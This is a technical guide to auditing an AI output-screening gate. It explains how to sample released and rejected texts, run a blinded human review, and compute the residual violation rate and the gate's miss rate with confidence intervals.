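In a simple random sample, every text on the list has the same chance of selection, and the share of violations in the sample estimates the residual rate directly. If reviewers find 13 violations among 3,000 sampled texts, they can conclude from the labels alone only that the 95,460 releases contain between 13 and 92,473 violations, because any of the unread texts could be a violation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these bounds from a confidence interval, which is much narrower because it relies on the random draw.

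Complaints are not a random sample, so they cannot give a violation rate. Suppose users complain about 30 texts and reviewers confirm that 12 are violations. If users report half of all violations, the true total is about 24, and if they report one in a hundred, it is about 1,200. The complaints do not show which total is closer. A review of texts flagged by a judge has the same weakness.

Such reviews are still useful for finding out why errors happen. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, reviewed 88 verdicts by LLM judges, chosen to cover different kinds of generator behaviour, and called the review a "mechanism audit, not prevalence estimate". None of the 25 apparent false alarms was actually a false alarm, mostly because the judges had found a different, real error. This explains why the judges disagreed with the labels, but it does not show that the judges never raise false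 alarms.

An auditor who expects violations to be concentrated in certain places can draw a stratified sample, as in the earlier design that used a second judge's flags. The groups can also be topics, user groups or ranges of the gate's score. The weighted estimate is:

**residual violation rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of releases × share of violations in the group's sample)**

Suppose 5,000 of the releases are about medication and 90,460 are not. Reviewers find 60 violations in 1,000 medication texts and 2 in 2,000 others. Weighting each group's violation rate by its share of releases gives an estimate of 0.0524 × 0.06 + 0.9476 × 0.001 = 0.41%. Dividing the 62 violations by the 3,000 texts reviewed would give 2.1%, five times too high.

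*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a human check on a sample drawn evenly across the levels of the judge's own output. The researchers caution that the results describe the judges' reliability on that sample, not their average agreement with humans over the benchmark's raw output.

### Dividing the reviews between groups

Proportional allocation gives each group a share of the reviews equal to its share of releases. Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of reviews, also takes account of how much labels vary within a group. For a group with violation rate r:

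**number of reviews in proportion to group size × √(r × (1 − r))**

The table below compares ways to split 3,000 reviews between two groups of released outputs. One grouping uses the second judge's flags from the previous section, with 87 violations among 2,939 flagged releases and 313 among the other 92,521. The other uses topic, with 300 violations among the 5,000 medication texts and 100 among the rest. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, which measure the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate of 0.42%.

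| Split of 3,000 reviews | Grouped by second judge's flags | Grouped by topic |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (simple random sample) | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Proportional | 0.118 | 0.115 |
| Equal | 0.146 | 0.087 |
| Neyman | 0.112 | 0.080 |

The flags help little because most of the missed violations are in the unflagged group. Grouping by topic helps much more. Neyman allocation assigns about 850 of the 3,000 reviews to medication texts and gives the precision of a simple random sample of about 6,500.

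An equal split works well for the topic groups only because the small group holds most of the violations. It worked badly when Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points under an equal split, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. The equal split put too many labels on confidence levels that few answers had. An auditor who doesn't know where the violations are should allocate proportionally, which is rarely worse than a simple random sample.

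Neyman allocation requires the violation rate of each group, which is what the audit is meant to find. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating it from a pilot of ten labels per group, adding 0.5 to the number of violations found so that no estimate is zero. Ten labels are too few when violations are rare, because most pilots would find none. Every group with none would get the same estimated rate of 0.5 / 11 = 4.5%, and allocation among them would depend only on group size. Rates from an earlier audit are a better guide.

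If the auditor uses a pilot, they should estimate the number of violations in each group by adding those found in the pilot to an estimate for the texts outside the pilot, based only on the second sample. They should not simply pool the two samples, because the pilot's results determined the size of the second.

Auditors can also group outputs by the gate's own score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups texts by the judge's confidence and bases the allocation on how uncertain the judge's labels seem in each group. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human ratings well. As with the second judge's flags, inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

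The risk is that a judge may be confident that a text is clean when it contains a violation the judge cannot detect, such as an omission, which would put the text in a group with few reviews. With 500 reviews in a group of 92,521 texts, each violation found adds 185 to the estimated total, so a single chance find raises the estimated residual rate by 0.19 percentage points. A later section covers a finer version of this design, which samples each text in proportion to a risk score.

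### Sampling the rejected candidates

A sample of released texts gives the residual rate but not the miss rate, which also depends on how many violations the gate caught. An auditor can count those only by reading rejected candidates. Levine warns lawyers of the same problem in document searches. If 1% of a collection is relevant, and 1% of the documents set aside as irrelevant are relevant too, the search has done no better than random guessing, even though 1% looks low.

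ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article on checking computer-assisted document searches, shows that the miss rate, the share of all relevant documents that the software missed, depends on how many it caught. In its example, reviewers sample 383 of the 100,000 documents the software set aside and find 5 relevant ones, suggesting that it missed between 400 and 3,000. The miss rate is then between 1% and 9% if the search had already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 9% and 43% if it had found only 4,000.

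The sample of rejected candidates can be much smaller than the sample of releases. In the running example, 35% of the 4,540 rejected candidates are violations. An auditor who read 300 rejected candidates could estimate the 1,600 caught violations to within about 15%. An auditor who read 3,000 releases could estimate the 400 missed violations only to within about 55%, so most of the uncertainty in the miss rate comes from the sample of releases.

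If the system regenerates after a rejection, one prompt can produce several rejected drafts. The list of rejected candidates should include all of them, and the miss rate is then calculated per draft rather than per prompt.

### When reviewers find no violations

Finding no violations in a sample does not mean that there are none among the releases, but it does set an upper limit on the rate. If a share p of releases are violations, one random text is acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n random texts are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

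**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If a random sample of n outputs contains no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. If the true rate were any higher, the sample would have contained at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

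| Texts reviewed, no violations found | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Chance of finding none if the true rate is 0.42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 66% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.00% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1000% | below 0.001% |

A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with about 950 violations among the 95,460 releases. The first gate releases 400 violations, and a sample of 300 from its releases would be clean more than a quarter of the time.

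Some operators may want a pass-or-fail test instead of an estimate. By the formula, 299 texts without a violation show that the rate is below 1%. (Levine's table gives 298 for a collection of 100,000, because sampling from a finite list is slightly more informative.) However, a rule that allows no violations often fails good systems. The first gate, whose rate of 0.42% is well below 1%, would fail this test 72% of the time.

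With a larger sample, the auditor can allow some violations. If the sample is 1,700 texts and the limit is 10 violations, a gate with a true rate of 1% would still fail about 95% of the time, while the first gate would fail about 11% of the time. The auditor must set the sample size and the limit in advance. Levine warns against extending a sample after seeing the result, since an auditor who keeps adding texts until the gate passes will pass gates that should fail.

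The upper bound is not an estimate of the rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using such bounds to be conservative may backfire when they enter later predictions or decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose reviewers read 300 texts on each of three equally common topics and find no violations. The average of the three bounds is 1%, but pooling all 900 texts gives a bound of 0.33%.

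### Estimating a rate near 0.4%

Sample-size calculators often suggest 385 items, which gives a margin of at most ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is useless for a rate near 0.4%. Levine gives the example of 3 relevant documents in a sample of 385. The ±5-point margin produces an interval from −4.22% to 5.78%, whereas an exact method gives 0.17% to 2.32%. (The next section but one explains how to calculate intervals for observed counts.)

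For planning, the usual formula for a simple random sample is enough. With an expected rate p and a margin d, both written as proportions, the number of reviews at 95% confidence is:

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²**

Dividing n by 1 + n/N adjusts it for a list of N texts. The table uses p = 0.004.

| Margin in percentage points | Reviews, very large list | Violations expected among them | Reviews, list of 95,460 |
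|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 3,830 | 15 | 3,680 |
| ±0.1 | 15,300 | 61 | 13,200 |
| ±0.05 | 61,200 | 245 | 37,300 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many reviews unless the sample is a large part of the list. At two minutes per text, a margin of ±0.2 percentage points takes about 120 hours of reading, and ±0.1 points takes about 440. Precision relative to the rate depends mainly on how many violations reviewers expect to find. About 15 are enough to estimate the rate to within half its value, and about 61 to within a quarter.

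The auditor can also work backwards from a target, as ACEDS does in a second example. A search has found 4,000 relevant documents, and the auditor has to show that these are at least 75% of the total. The search may therefore have missed at most 1,333, or 1.33% of the 100,000 documents set aside. If the expected rate is 0.65%, a sample of 1,078 documents with no more than 7 relevant ones is enough to show that the true rate is below 1.33%.

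This plan has a weakness that also affects gate audits. If the true rate is exactly the expected 0.65%, the sample will contain 7 relevant documents on average. About 40% of the time it will contain more than 7, and the search will miss its target. An auditor who wants a good chance of showing that a gate meets its target needs a larger sample than this calculation gives.

### Several messages from one conversation

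Violations in the same conversation tend to occur together, because the same hard question or missing document affects several replies. If reviewers read whole conversations, five messages from one of them usually provide less information than five messages from different ones. A standard adjustment multiplies the required sample size by the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the number of messages reviewed per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between labels within a conversation, from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for identical ones. With five messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so a margin of ±0.2 points requires about 6,900 reviews instead of 3,830, drawn from about 1,380 conversations. This may still take less time than reviewing 3,830 messages from separate conversations, if reviewers have to read the earlier turns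 to judge each message.

The upper bound for a clean sample needs the same adjustment. If 300 messages without a violation come from 60 conversations, a design effect of 1.8 makes them equivalent to 167 independent messages, and the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. If all the messages in a conversation had the same label, there would be only 60 independent observations and the bound would be 4.9%.

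A simple random sample of individual messages needs no adjustment for the design effect when the aim is to estimate the rate for the list itself, even if some messages share a conversation. Picking conversations at random and reading one message from each also avoids the design effect, but it gives messages in long conversations a smaller chance of selection, so the auditor has to weight each message by the number of messages in its conversation. A cap on outputs per group, like EvoCowork's limit of two per task, also makes the chances of selection unequal, so the estimated rate needs weights.

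The correlation is usually unknown before the first audit. Afterwards, the auditor can measure it, or skip the formula and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole conversations from the audit data. Selvam and Ghosh had 2,683 verdicts, many of which shared a source record, so they resampled whole records 10,000 times to keep those verdicts together.

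## Running the blinded human review

In the running example, the reviewers receive 3,000 of the 95,460 released texts and 300 of the 4,540 rejected candidates, and label each as a violation or acceptable. The audit is blinded if they do not know the gate's verdict on a text or, when the audit compares two versions of a system, which version wrote it. An adjudicator, usually someone with more expertise, makes the final decision on contested texts.

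| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Write a rubric with examples | Reviewers apply different versions of the rule |
| Train reviewers on texts outside the sample | Early labels follow a looser or stricter standard than later ones |
| Remove gate verdicts, scores and condition labels | Reviewers repeat the gate's mistakes |
| Shuffle released and rejected texts together | Reviewers are stricter with one group than with the other |
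| Have two people rate at least part of the sample | One reviewer's mistakes go unnoticed |
| Adjudicate every flag | False alarms inflate the rate |
| Log what reviewers could see | A text looks acceptable because the evidence against it was missing |

### Rubric and training

A rubric turns the written rule into questions a reviewer can answer about a single text. If the rule requires answers about payments to state any fee, the rubric should specify whether a link to a price list is enough. The rubric should include borderline examples as well as obvious ones, with a reason for each label. Reviewers then practise on texts outside the sample and compare their labels, so that the rubric's author can fix unclear wording before the audit starts.

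The review form should require the same effort for either label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. A form that requires a written explanation only for violations creates a similar incentive to mark texts as acceptable. Accuracy bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment, so paying reviewers more for correct labels may not solve the problem.

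### Hiding the gate's verdict

Every released text that the gate checked has passed, and a reviewer who knows this may read the text less critically. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who work with automated systems in settings such as aviation overlook problems that the system fails to flag, which is the error an audit of released outputs most needs to avoid.

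Seeing a model's suggested labels can change the labels people choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to assign themes to quotes from community conversations, with five people per quote. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others worked unaided. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed how common some themes appeared to be. One theme rose from 4 of 200 quotes to 19, so an audit using the assisted labels would have reported almost five times the unaided rate.

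These were subjective labels from non-specialists, but experts are affected too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. Even after putting a breast image in the right category, trainees in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* changed their management plan to follow a wrong AI estimate 19% of the time.

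Even with the verdict column removed, a file name, a confidence score or a difference in formatting can reveal the gate's verdict, so the auditor should export all texts through the same template. The text itself can also contain clues. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) hid from four clinicians which answers health workers had written with ChatGPT's help. But the answers written with ChatGPT averaged about 120 words and the others about 75, so the clinicians may have been able to guess. The auditor can test the blinding by asking reviewers, after they finish, to guess the gate's verdict on some of the texts.

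### Why released and rejected texts belong in one pile

Violations make up 0.42% of the released texts and 35% of the rejected ones, so reviewers who read the two groups separately may apply a different standard to each. In *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, Dimm argues that reviewers in legal document searches may make different mistakes, or treat borderline documents differently, when two samples contain very different shares of relevant documents. Dimm also warns against reading only the documents the search set aside, because any drift in the reviewer's standard then affects the count of missed documents but not the count of documents found.

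US courts have ordered parties to mix their samples. The protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Northern District of Illinois, 2018) combines 500 documents marked relevant in the original review, 500 that human reviewers marked irrelevant and 2,000 that software excluded. A lawyer who knows the subject labels all 3,000 without learning which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it. The protocol in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) has the same requirement.

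Research on medical screening supports the concern. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, since the second was plainly an experiment, but Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

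*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift and then measured the effect of adding a machine's verdict. The study used 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer.

| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, half of cases with cancer | 81% | 67% |
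| The same study radiologists, shown the AI's verdicts | 75% | 86% |
| The AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The AI's verdicts moved the radiologists' error rates towards the AI's own. The first two rows come from different radiologists, who had different patient information, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap between the rows.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. It found that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias.

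People can also widen a category as clear members of it become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people did this when sorting items without feedback. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* reports a small effect of this kind, in which people counted milder symptoms as mental illness when severe ones were rarer. Checking a text against a rule involves both searching and categorising, so when violations are rare, reviewers might miss them or might start to flag trivial faults.

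The miss rate shows why a shared standard matters. Suppose reviewers find 70% of violations in a pile of released texts and 88% in a separate pile of rejected ones, as in the mammogram study, and adjudicators remove all false alarms. Scaled up, they would find 280 of the 400 released violations and 1,408 of the 1,600 rejected ones, for a miss rate of 280 / 1,688, or 17%, instead of the true 20%. If they find the same share s in both groups, s cancels:

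**400s / (400s + 1,600s) = 20%**

The cancellation works only for the miss rate, so the residual rate would still be too low by the factor s. Mixing the two groups also doesn't make them equally difficult, and violations the gate missed may be harder for people to spot too.

The auditor should shuffle the whole sample, because reading all of one group before the other could carry the standard used for the first group over to the second. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found persistent effects of this kind.

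### How reviewer errors change the estimate

A human reviewer has a sensitivity and a specificity, just as the gate does. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of violations and correctly accepts 99% of acceptable texts. With a true residual rate of 0.42%, the share of released texts that the reviewer flags is:

**0.0042 × 0.80 + 0.9958 × 0.01 = 0.0133**

The observed rate is 1.3%, about three times the true rate. Acceptable texts outnumber violations by more than 200 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces more flags than actual violations do. Small changes in specificity change the observed rate a lot. It would be 2.3% at a specificity of 0.98 and 0.83% at 0.995.

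In the sample of 3,000, this reviewer flags about 40 texts, of which 10 are violations. An adjudicator who re-reads all 40 without error removes the 30 false alarms, which lowers the estimated rate to 0.34%. The estimate is now too low, because the reviewer missed two or three violations that the adjudicator never saw.

| Method | Violations counted in 3,000 texts | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
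| Truth | 12.6 | 0.42% |
| One reviewer, no adjudication | 39.9 | 1.33% |
| One reviewer, every flag adjudicated | 10.1 | 0.34% |
| Two reviewers, every flag from either adjudicated | 12.1 | 0.40% |

The last row assumes that the two reviewers err independently, so together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of violations. Reviewers who find the same violations difficult will miss more. This design doubles the reading and sends about 72 texts to adjudication instead of 40.

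Adjudicators make mistakes too. If one wrongly upheld a tenth of the 30 false alarms, the count for a single reviewer would rise from 10 to 13, which is close to the truth only because two errors happen to cancel. Adjudicators should also work without seeing the gate's verdict or knowing whether one reviewer or both flagged a text. Adding some unflagged texts to their pile keeps them from assuming that everything in it is suspect.

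Re-reading a sample of unflagged texts is an inefficient way to find violations the reviewer missed. Only two or three of the 2,960 texts the reviewer accepted are violations, so re-reading 300 would probably find none.

### Planting known violations

The auditor can measure a reviewer's sensitivity by adding texts known to be violations. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system already used in airports, which projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tracks how many each screener finds. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use planted mammograms in the same way.

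Suppose the auditor shuffles 100 planted violations into the sample and the reviewer flags 80. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. Dividing the adjudicated rate by it gives:

**0.34% / 0.80 = 0.42%**

The uncertainty in the sensitivity alone puts the corrected rate between about 0.39% and 0.47%, and the small number of violations in the sample widens that range. The auditor must exclude the planted texts from the violation count, because they would far outnumber the 13 or so real violations.

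If the planted texts are too easy, the correction is too small. If a reviewer catches 95 of 100 blatant planted violations but only 80% of real ones, the corrected rate would be 0.34% / 0.95 = 0.35%, still well below the true 0.42%. Confirmed violations from the rejected pile are convenient to plant, but the gate caught all of them, so they are probably easier than the violations it released. Better sources are violations that people found in earlier audits of released texts, and acceptable texts that an expert has altered, for example by deleting a required fee. Evans and colleagues included cancers that an earlier reader had missed but that were visible in retrospect. Even these sources leave out violations that nobody has recognised, so they may still overstate the reviewer's sensitivity.

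Planted texts can also change the performance they are meant to measure. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched displays of letters for a rare T or O, and the experimenters inserted extra displays that always contained a target. Detection improved, but the gain for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the inserted displays. If most planted violations contain insults, reviewers may get better at finding insults but not at noticing missing allergy warnings. The planted set should therefore resemble the expected mix of violations, and the auditor should check sensitivity separately for each important type.

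Reviewers should not learn during the audit which texts were planted or whether their labels were right. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback after every item made people more reluctant to report rare targets. Planting texts also does not replace a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) identifies lapses of attention as the main cause of missed rare targets, so shorter sessions may help.

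### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two reviewers give the same label. It is the simplest measure of agreement, but it is almost useless when violations are rare. Two reviewers with the error rates above would agree on 97.9% of released texts, but a reviewer who marked everything acceptable without reading it would agree with either of them on 98.7%.

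Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It compares the observed agreement with what two reviewers would reach if each flagged texts at their usual rate but independently of the other:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewer who accepts everything scores 0. Two reviewers who each flag 1.33% of texts would agree by chance on 97.4% of them, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Their observed agreement is 97.89%, so their kappa is (0.9789 − 0.9737) / (1 − 0.9737) = 0.20, which many readers would call poor.

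The next table shows the same two reviewers on three samples, assuming their errors are independent. Positive agreement is the share of one reviewer's flags that the other also made.

| Sample | Share of violations | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released texts only | 0.42% | 97.9% | 0.20 | 21% |
| Released and rejected texts, mixed | 3.6% | 96.9% | 0.59 | 60% |
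| Half violations | 50% | 83.0% | 0.65 | 79% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, yet kappa more than triples from the first row to the last while raw agreement falls by 15 points. Kappa from a balanced training set is therefore a poor guide to the kappa to expect in the audit. The low kappa in the first row is still informative, because most of the flags in that sample are false alarms that a second reviewer would not repeat. It is a reason to adjudicate the flags, but it alone does not show that the reviewers are careless.

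An audit should report the counts behind these statistics: how many texts both reviewers flagged, how many only one flagged and how many neither did. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, report both raw agreement and kappa for a blind check of an LLM judge. The human and the judge agreed on 94.4% of items on one task, with a kappa of 0.64, and on 83.3% on another, with a kappa of 0.57. The two tasks look further apart on raw agreement alone than on kappa alone.

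If only part of the sample gets a second rating, that part should include the planted and rejected texts, because a random fifth of the 3,000 released texts would contain only two or three violations. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate, since two reviewers can share a blind spot or copy the same suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, showing annotators the same suggestions made their labels more alike.

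### Adjudicating disputed rules

Reviewers may disagree because one of them missed something or because they interpret a rule differently. These cases are easier to tell apart if each reviewer marks the relevant passage and names the part of the rubric it breaks. Pointing out an overlooked sentence usually settles the disagreement. If both reviewers have read the sentence and still disagree, the rubric may be unclear, or experts may hold different views about what counts as a violation.

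Trained experts may still apply different standards. The clinicians in Munnee and colleagues' study attended an orientation on the rubric, yet safety had the lowest agreement of the six criteria. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.50 for answers written with ChatGPT and 0.44 for the others, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 for overall preference. Safety scores clustered near the top of the scale, which can lower kappa, but accuracy scores did too and had kappas of about 0.6.

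When experts disagree about how a rule applies to a text, a majority vote produces a single label that may depend on who was on the panel. The auditor can instead apply a strict and a lenient reading of the rule and report both rates. Suppose a rule forbids individual medical advice, and experts disagree about whether giving the usual adult dose of a painkiller breaks it. If adjudicators review 3,000 texts and find 9 violations under both readings and another 8 under the strict one only, the violation rate is 0.30% under the lenient reading and 0.57% under the strict one. Each rate needs its own confidence interval, because an interval around one rate does not account for disagreement about the rule.

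Borderline texts matter most when the audit has a pass mark. Dimm points out that if a test allows no violations, one decision to treat a borderline document as irrelevant can turn a failure into a pass. Before anyone sees the labels, the auditor should decide how borderline texts will count toward the pass mark.

Adjudicators may use a model's opinion once the human labels have been recorded. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' attributes, annotators saw a model's labels only after recording their own. An expert then reviewed the disagreements, and in several cases the model had detected something that people had overlooked. An audit that follows this order should keep the annotators' first labels, since only those are blind.

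### Records, independence and reviewer welfare

For each text, the log should record the rubric version, the reviewer, the first and final labels, and exactly what the reviewer saw on screen. Zeng and colleagues found that their stored texts were cut off at 600 characters. In 13% of the items they sampled, the phrase that had triggered a flag came after the cutoff, so the judge could not see it. A human reviewer given a shortened conversation or no source document would have the same problem, and without a log the auditor could not diagnose it afterwards.

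Reviewers should have no stake in the result. Someone who built the gate has a reason to read doubtful texts generously, and blinding only partly prevents this because they may recognise the gate's typical rejections. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed lawyers from the original review to label the validation sample, but the other side received a table of all the labels and the non-privileged relevant documents that the review had missed. An operator that has to use its own staff could similarly let an outsider check a sample of their decisions.

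User conversations may contain names, health details or other private information, so reviewers' access should be restricted. The auditor can also replace identifying details, as long as the replacements preserve the information needed to apply the rule. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and birth dates but kept the true year of birth. If the rule forbids disclosing personal data, blacking out that data would hide the violations, so the auditor should replace it with a label such as "real phone number".

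Mixing in rejected texts raises the share of violations among the texts reviewers read from 0.42% to 3.6%, and some of the rejected texts may be distressing. Reviewers should know this in advance and be able to take breaks or decline a text. The auditor should pass declined texts to another reviewer, because dropping them would remove some of the worst violations from the estimate. *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes modifying hateful text to protect moderators' mental well-being. In an audit, softened wording could change the label, so someone has to check the original before the label is final.

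## Computing the residual rate and the gate's miss rate

Once reviewers have labelled the samples, the auditor can calculate the residual rate from the released sample and the miss rate from both samples. Suppose an audit of the running example covers 2,000 of the 95,460 released texts and 400 of the 4,540 rejected candidates, drawn at random. Reviewers find 8 violations in the released sample and confirm 141 in the rejected sample. The auditor does not know the true totals, which are 400 missed violations and 1,600 caught ones.

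The intervals in this section treat the human labels as correct, so they account for sampling error but not for the reviewer errors described in the previous section.

### The residual rate and its interval

The estimated residual rate is 8 / 2,000 = 0.40%. Multiplying it by 95,460 gives about 382 released violations.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated audits. The simplest version, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.12% to 0.68%. It works badly for rare events because it is symmetric, while the real uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it. If reviewers found no violations, the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

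The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each possible limit would imply, instead of the one implied by the observed rate. With observed rate p, sample size n and z = 1.96, its limits are:

**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

For 8 violations in 2,000 texts, the limits are 0.20% and 0.79%, or about 190 to 750 released violations. The table compares this interval with three others. The last column, from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), gives the average share of intervals that contain the true rate for samples of only 20 items.

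| Method | Residual rate | Released violations | Average coverage, 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.12% to 0.68% | 120 to 650 | 85.1% |
| Wilson | 0.20% to 0.79% | 190 to 750 | 95.3% |
| Jeffreys | 0.19% to 0.75% | 180 to 720 | 95.1% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.17% to 0.79% | 165 to 750 | 97.7% |

The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but it is wider than necessary for most rates. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are designed to average 95% coverage, so their coverage falls a little short at some rates. Either suits a published estimate, but an auditor who has to certify that a rate is below a limit should use the exact method, because the guarantee matters more than the width. The exact method is also safer for a claim that at least a certain number of violations got through, because a one-sided Wilson lower limit lies above the true rate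 too often when violations are rare.

These formulas assume a simple random sample of texts. If reviewers read whole conversations and the design effect is 1.8, as in the earlier example, the auditor should divide both counts by 1.8 before applying the Wilson formula. This gives effective counts of 4.4 violations in 1,111 texts, and the interval widens to 0.16%–0.98%.

### Why the miss rate needs both samples

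The miss rate compares the violations that got through with all violations, so the auditor has to estimate two totals:

**missed violations = released outputs × share of violations in the released sample**

**caught violations = rejected candidates × share of violations in the rejected sample**

**miss rate = missed violations / (missed violations + caught violations)**

The audit gives 95,460 × 8 / 2,000 = 382 missed violations and 4,540 × 141 / 400 = 1,600 caught ones. The estimated miss rate is 382 / 1,982, or 19%.

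The released sample supplies only the 382. The next table keeps that result fixed and changes what reviewers find among the 400 rejected candidates.

| Violations among 400 rejected candidates | Estimated caught | Estimated missed | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4,540 | 382 | 8% |
| 141 | 1,600 | 382 | 19% |
| 34 | 386 | 382 | 50% |
| 9 | 102 | 382 | 79% |
| 0 | 0 | 382 | 100% |

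All five gates have an estimated residual rate of 0.40%. The gate with 9 confirmed violations misses about four in five violations, but 99.6% of the texts its users receive are acceptable because the generator produced only about 484 violations in 100,000 texts.

### Carrying both uncertainties into the miss rate

The estimated miss rate of 19% is subject to sampling error from two samples. Combining the lowest plausible number of missed violations with the highest plausible number of caught ones gives 10%, and the reverse gives 35%. This range is too wide for a 95% interval, because both samples are unlikely to be that far off in directions that push the miss rate the same way.

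Webber studied this problem for document searches, where recall is one minus the miss rate. One of the methods simulates many possible pairs of totals. Applied to the audit, it works as follows:

1. Draw a plausible violation rate for the 93,460 unread releases from a beta distribution with parameters 8.5 and 1,992.5. These are the 8 violations and 1,992 acceptable texts in the sample, each plus a half.
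2. Multiply the rate by 93,460 and add the 8 violations already found.
3. Do the same for the 4,140 unread rejected candidates, using parameters 141.5 and 259.5, and add the 141 already confirmed.
4. Calculate the miss rate from the two totals.
5. Repeat 40,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

The interval is about 10% to 31%. In Webber's tests, this method was mostly accurate, but its intervals were too narrow when the sample was a large part of the population. The recommended version handles that case by replacing the beta distribution with a beta-binomial. The change makes almost no difference here because reviewers read only 2% of the releases and 9% of the rejected candidates. For a stratified audit, the auditor draws a rate for each group and adds up the totals.

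An auditor without simulation software can approximate the interval by treating the 1,600 caught violations as exact and putting the two Wilson limits for missed violations into the formula. The result is 11% to 32%. This shortcut works because the released sample accounts for about 97% of the variance in the estimated miss rate. For the same reason, labelling more rejected candidates would hardly narrow the interval. Reading 8,000 releases instead of 2,000 would narrow it to about 14% to 25% if the auditor found 32 violations.

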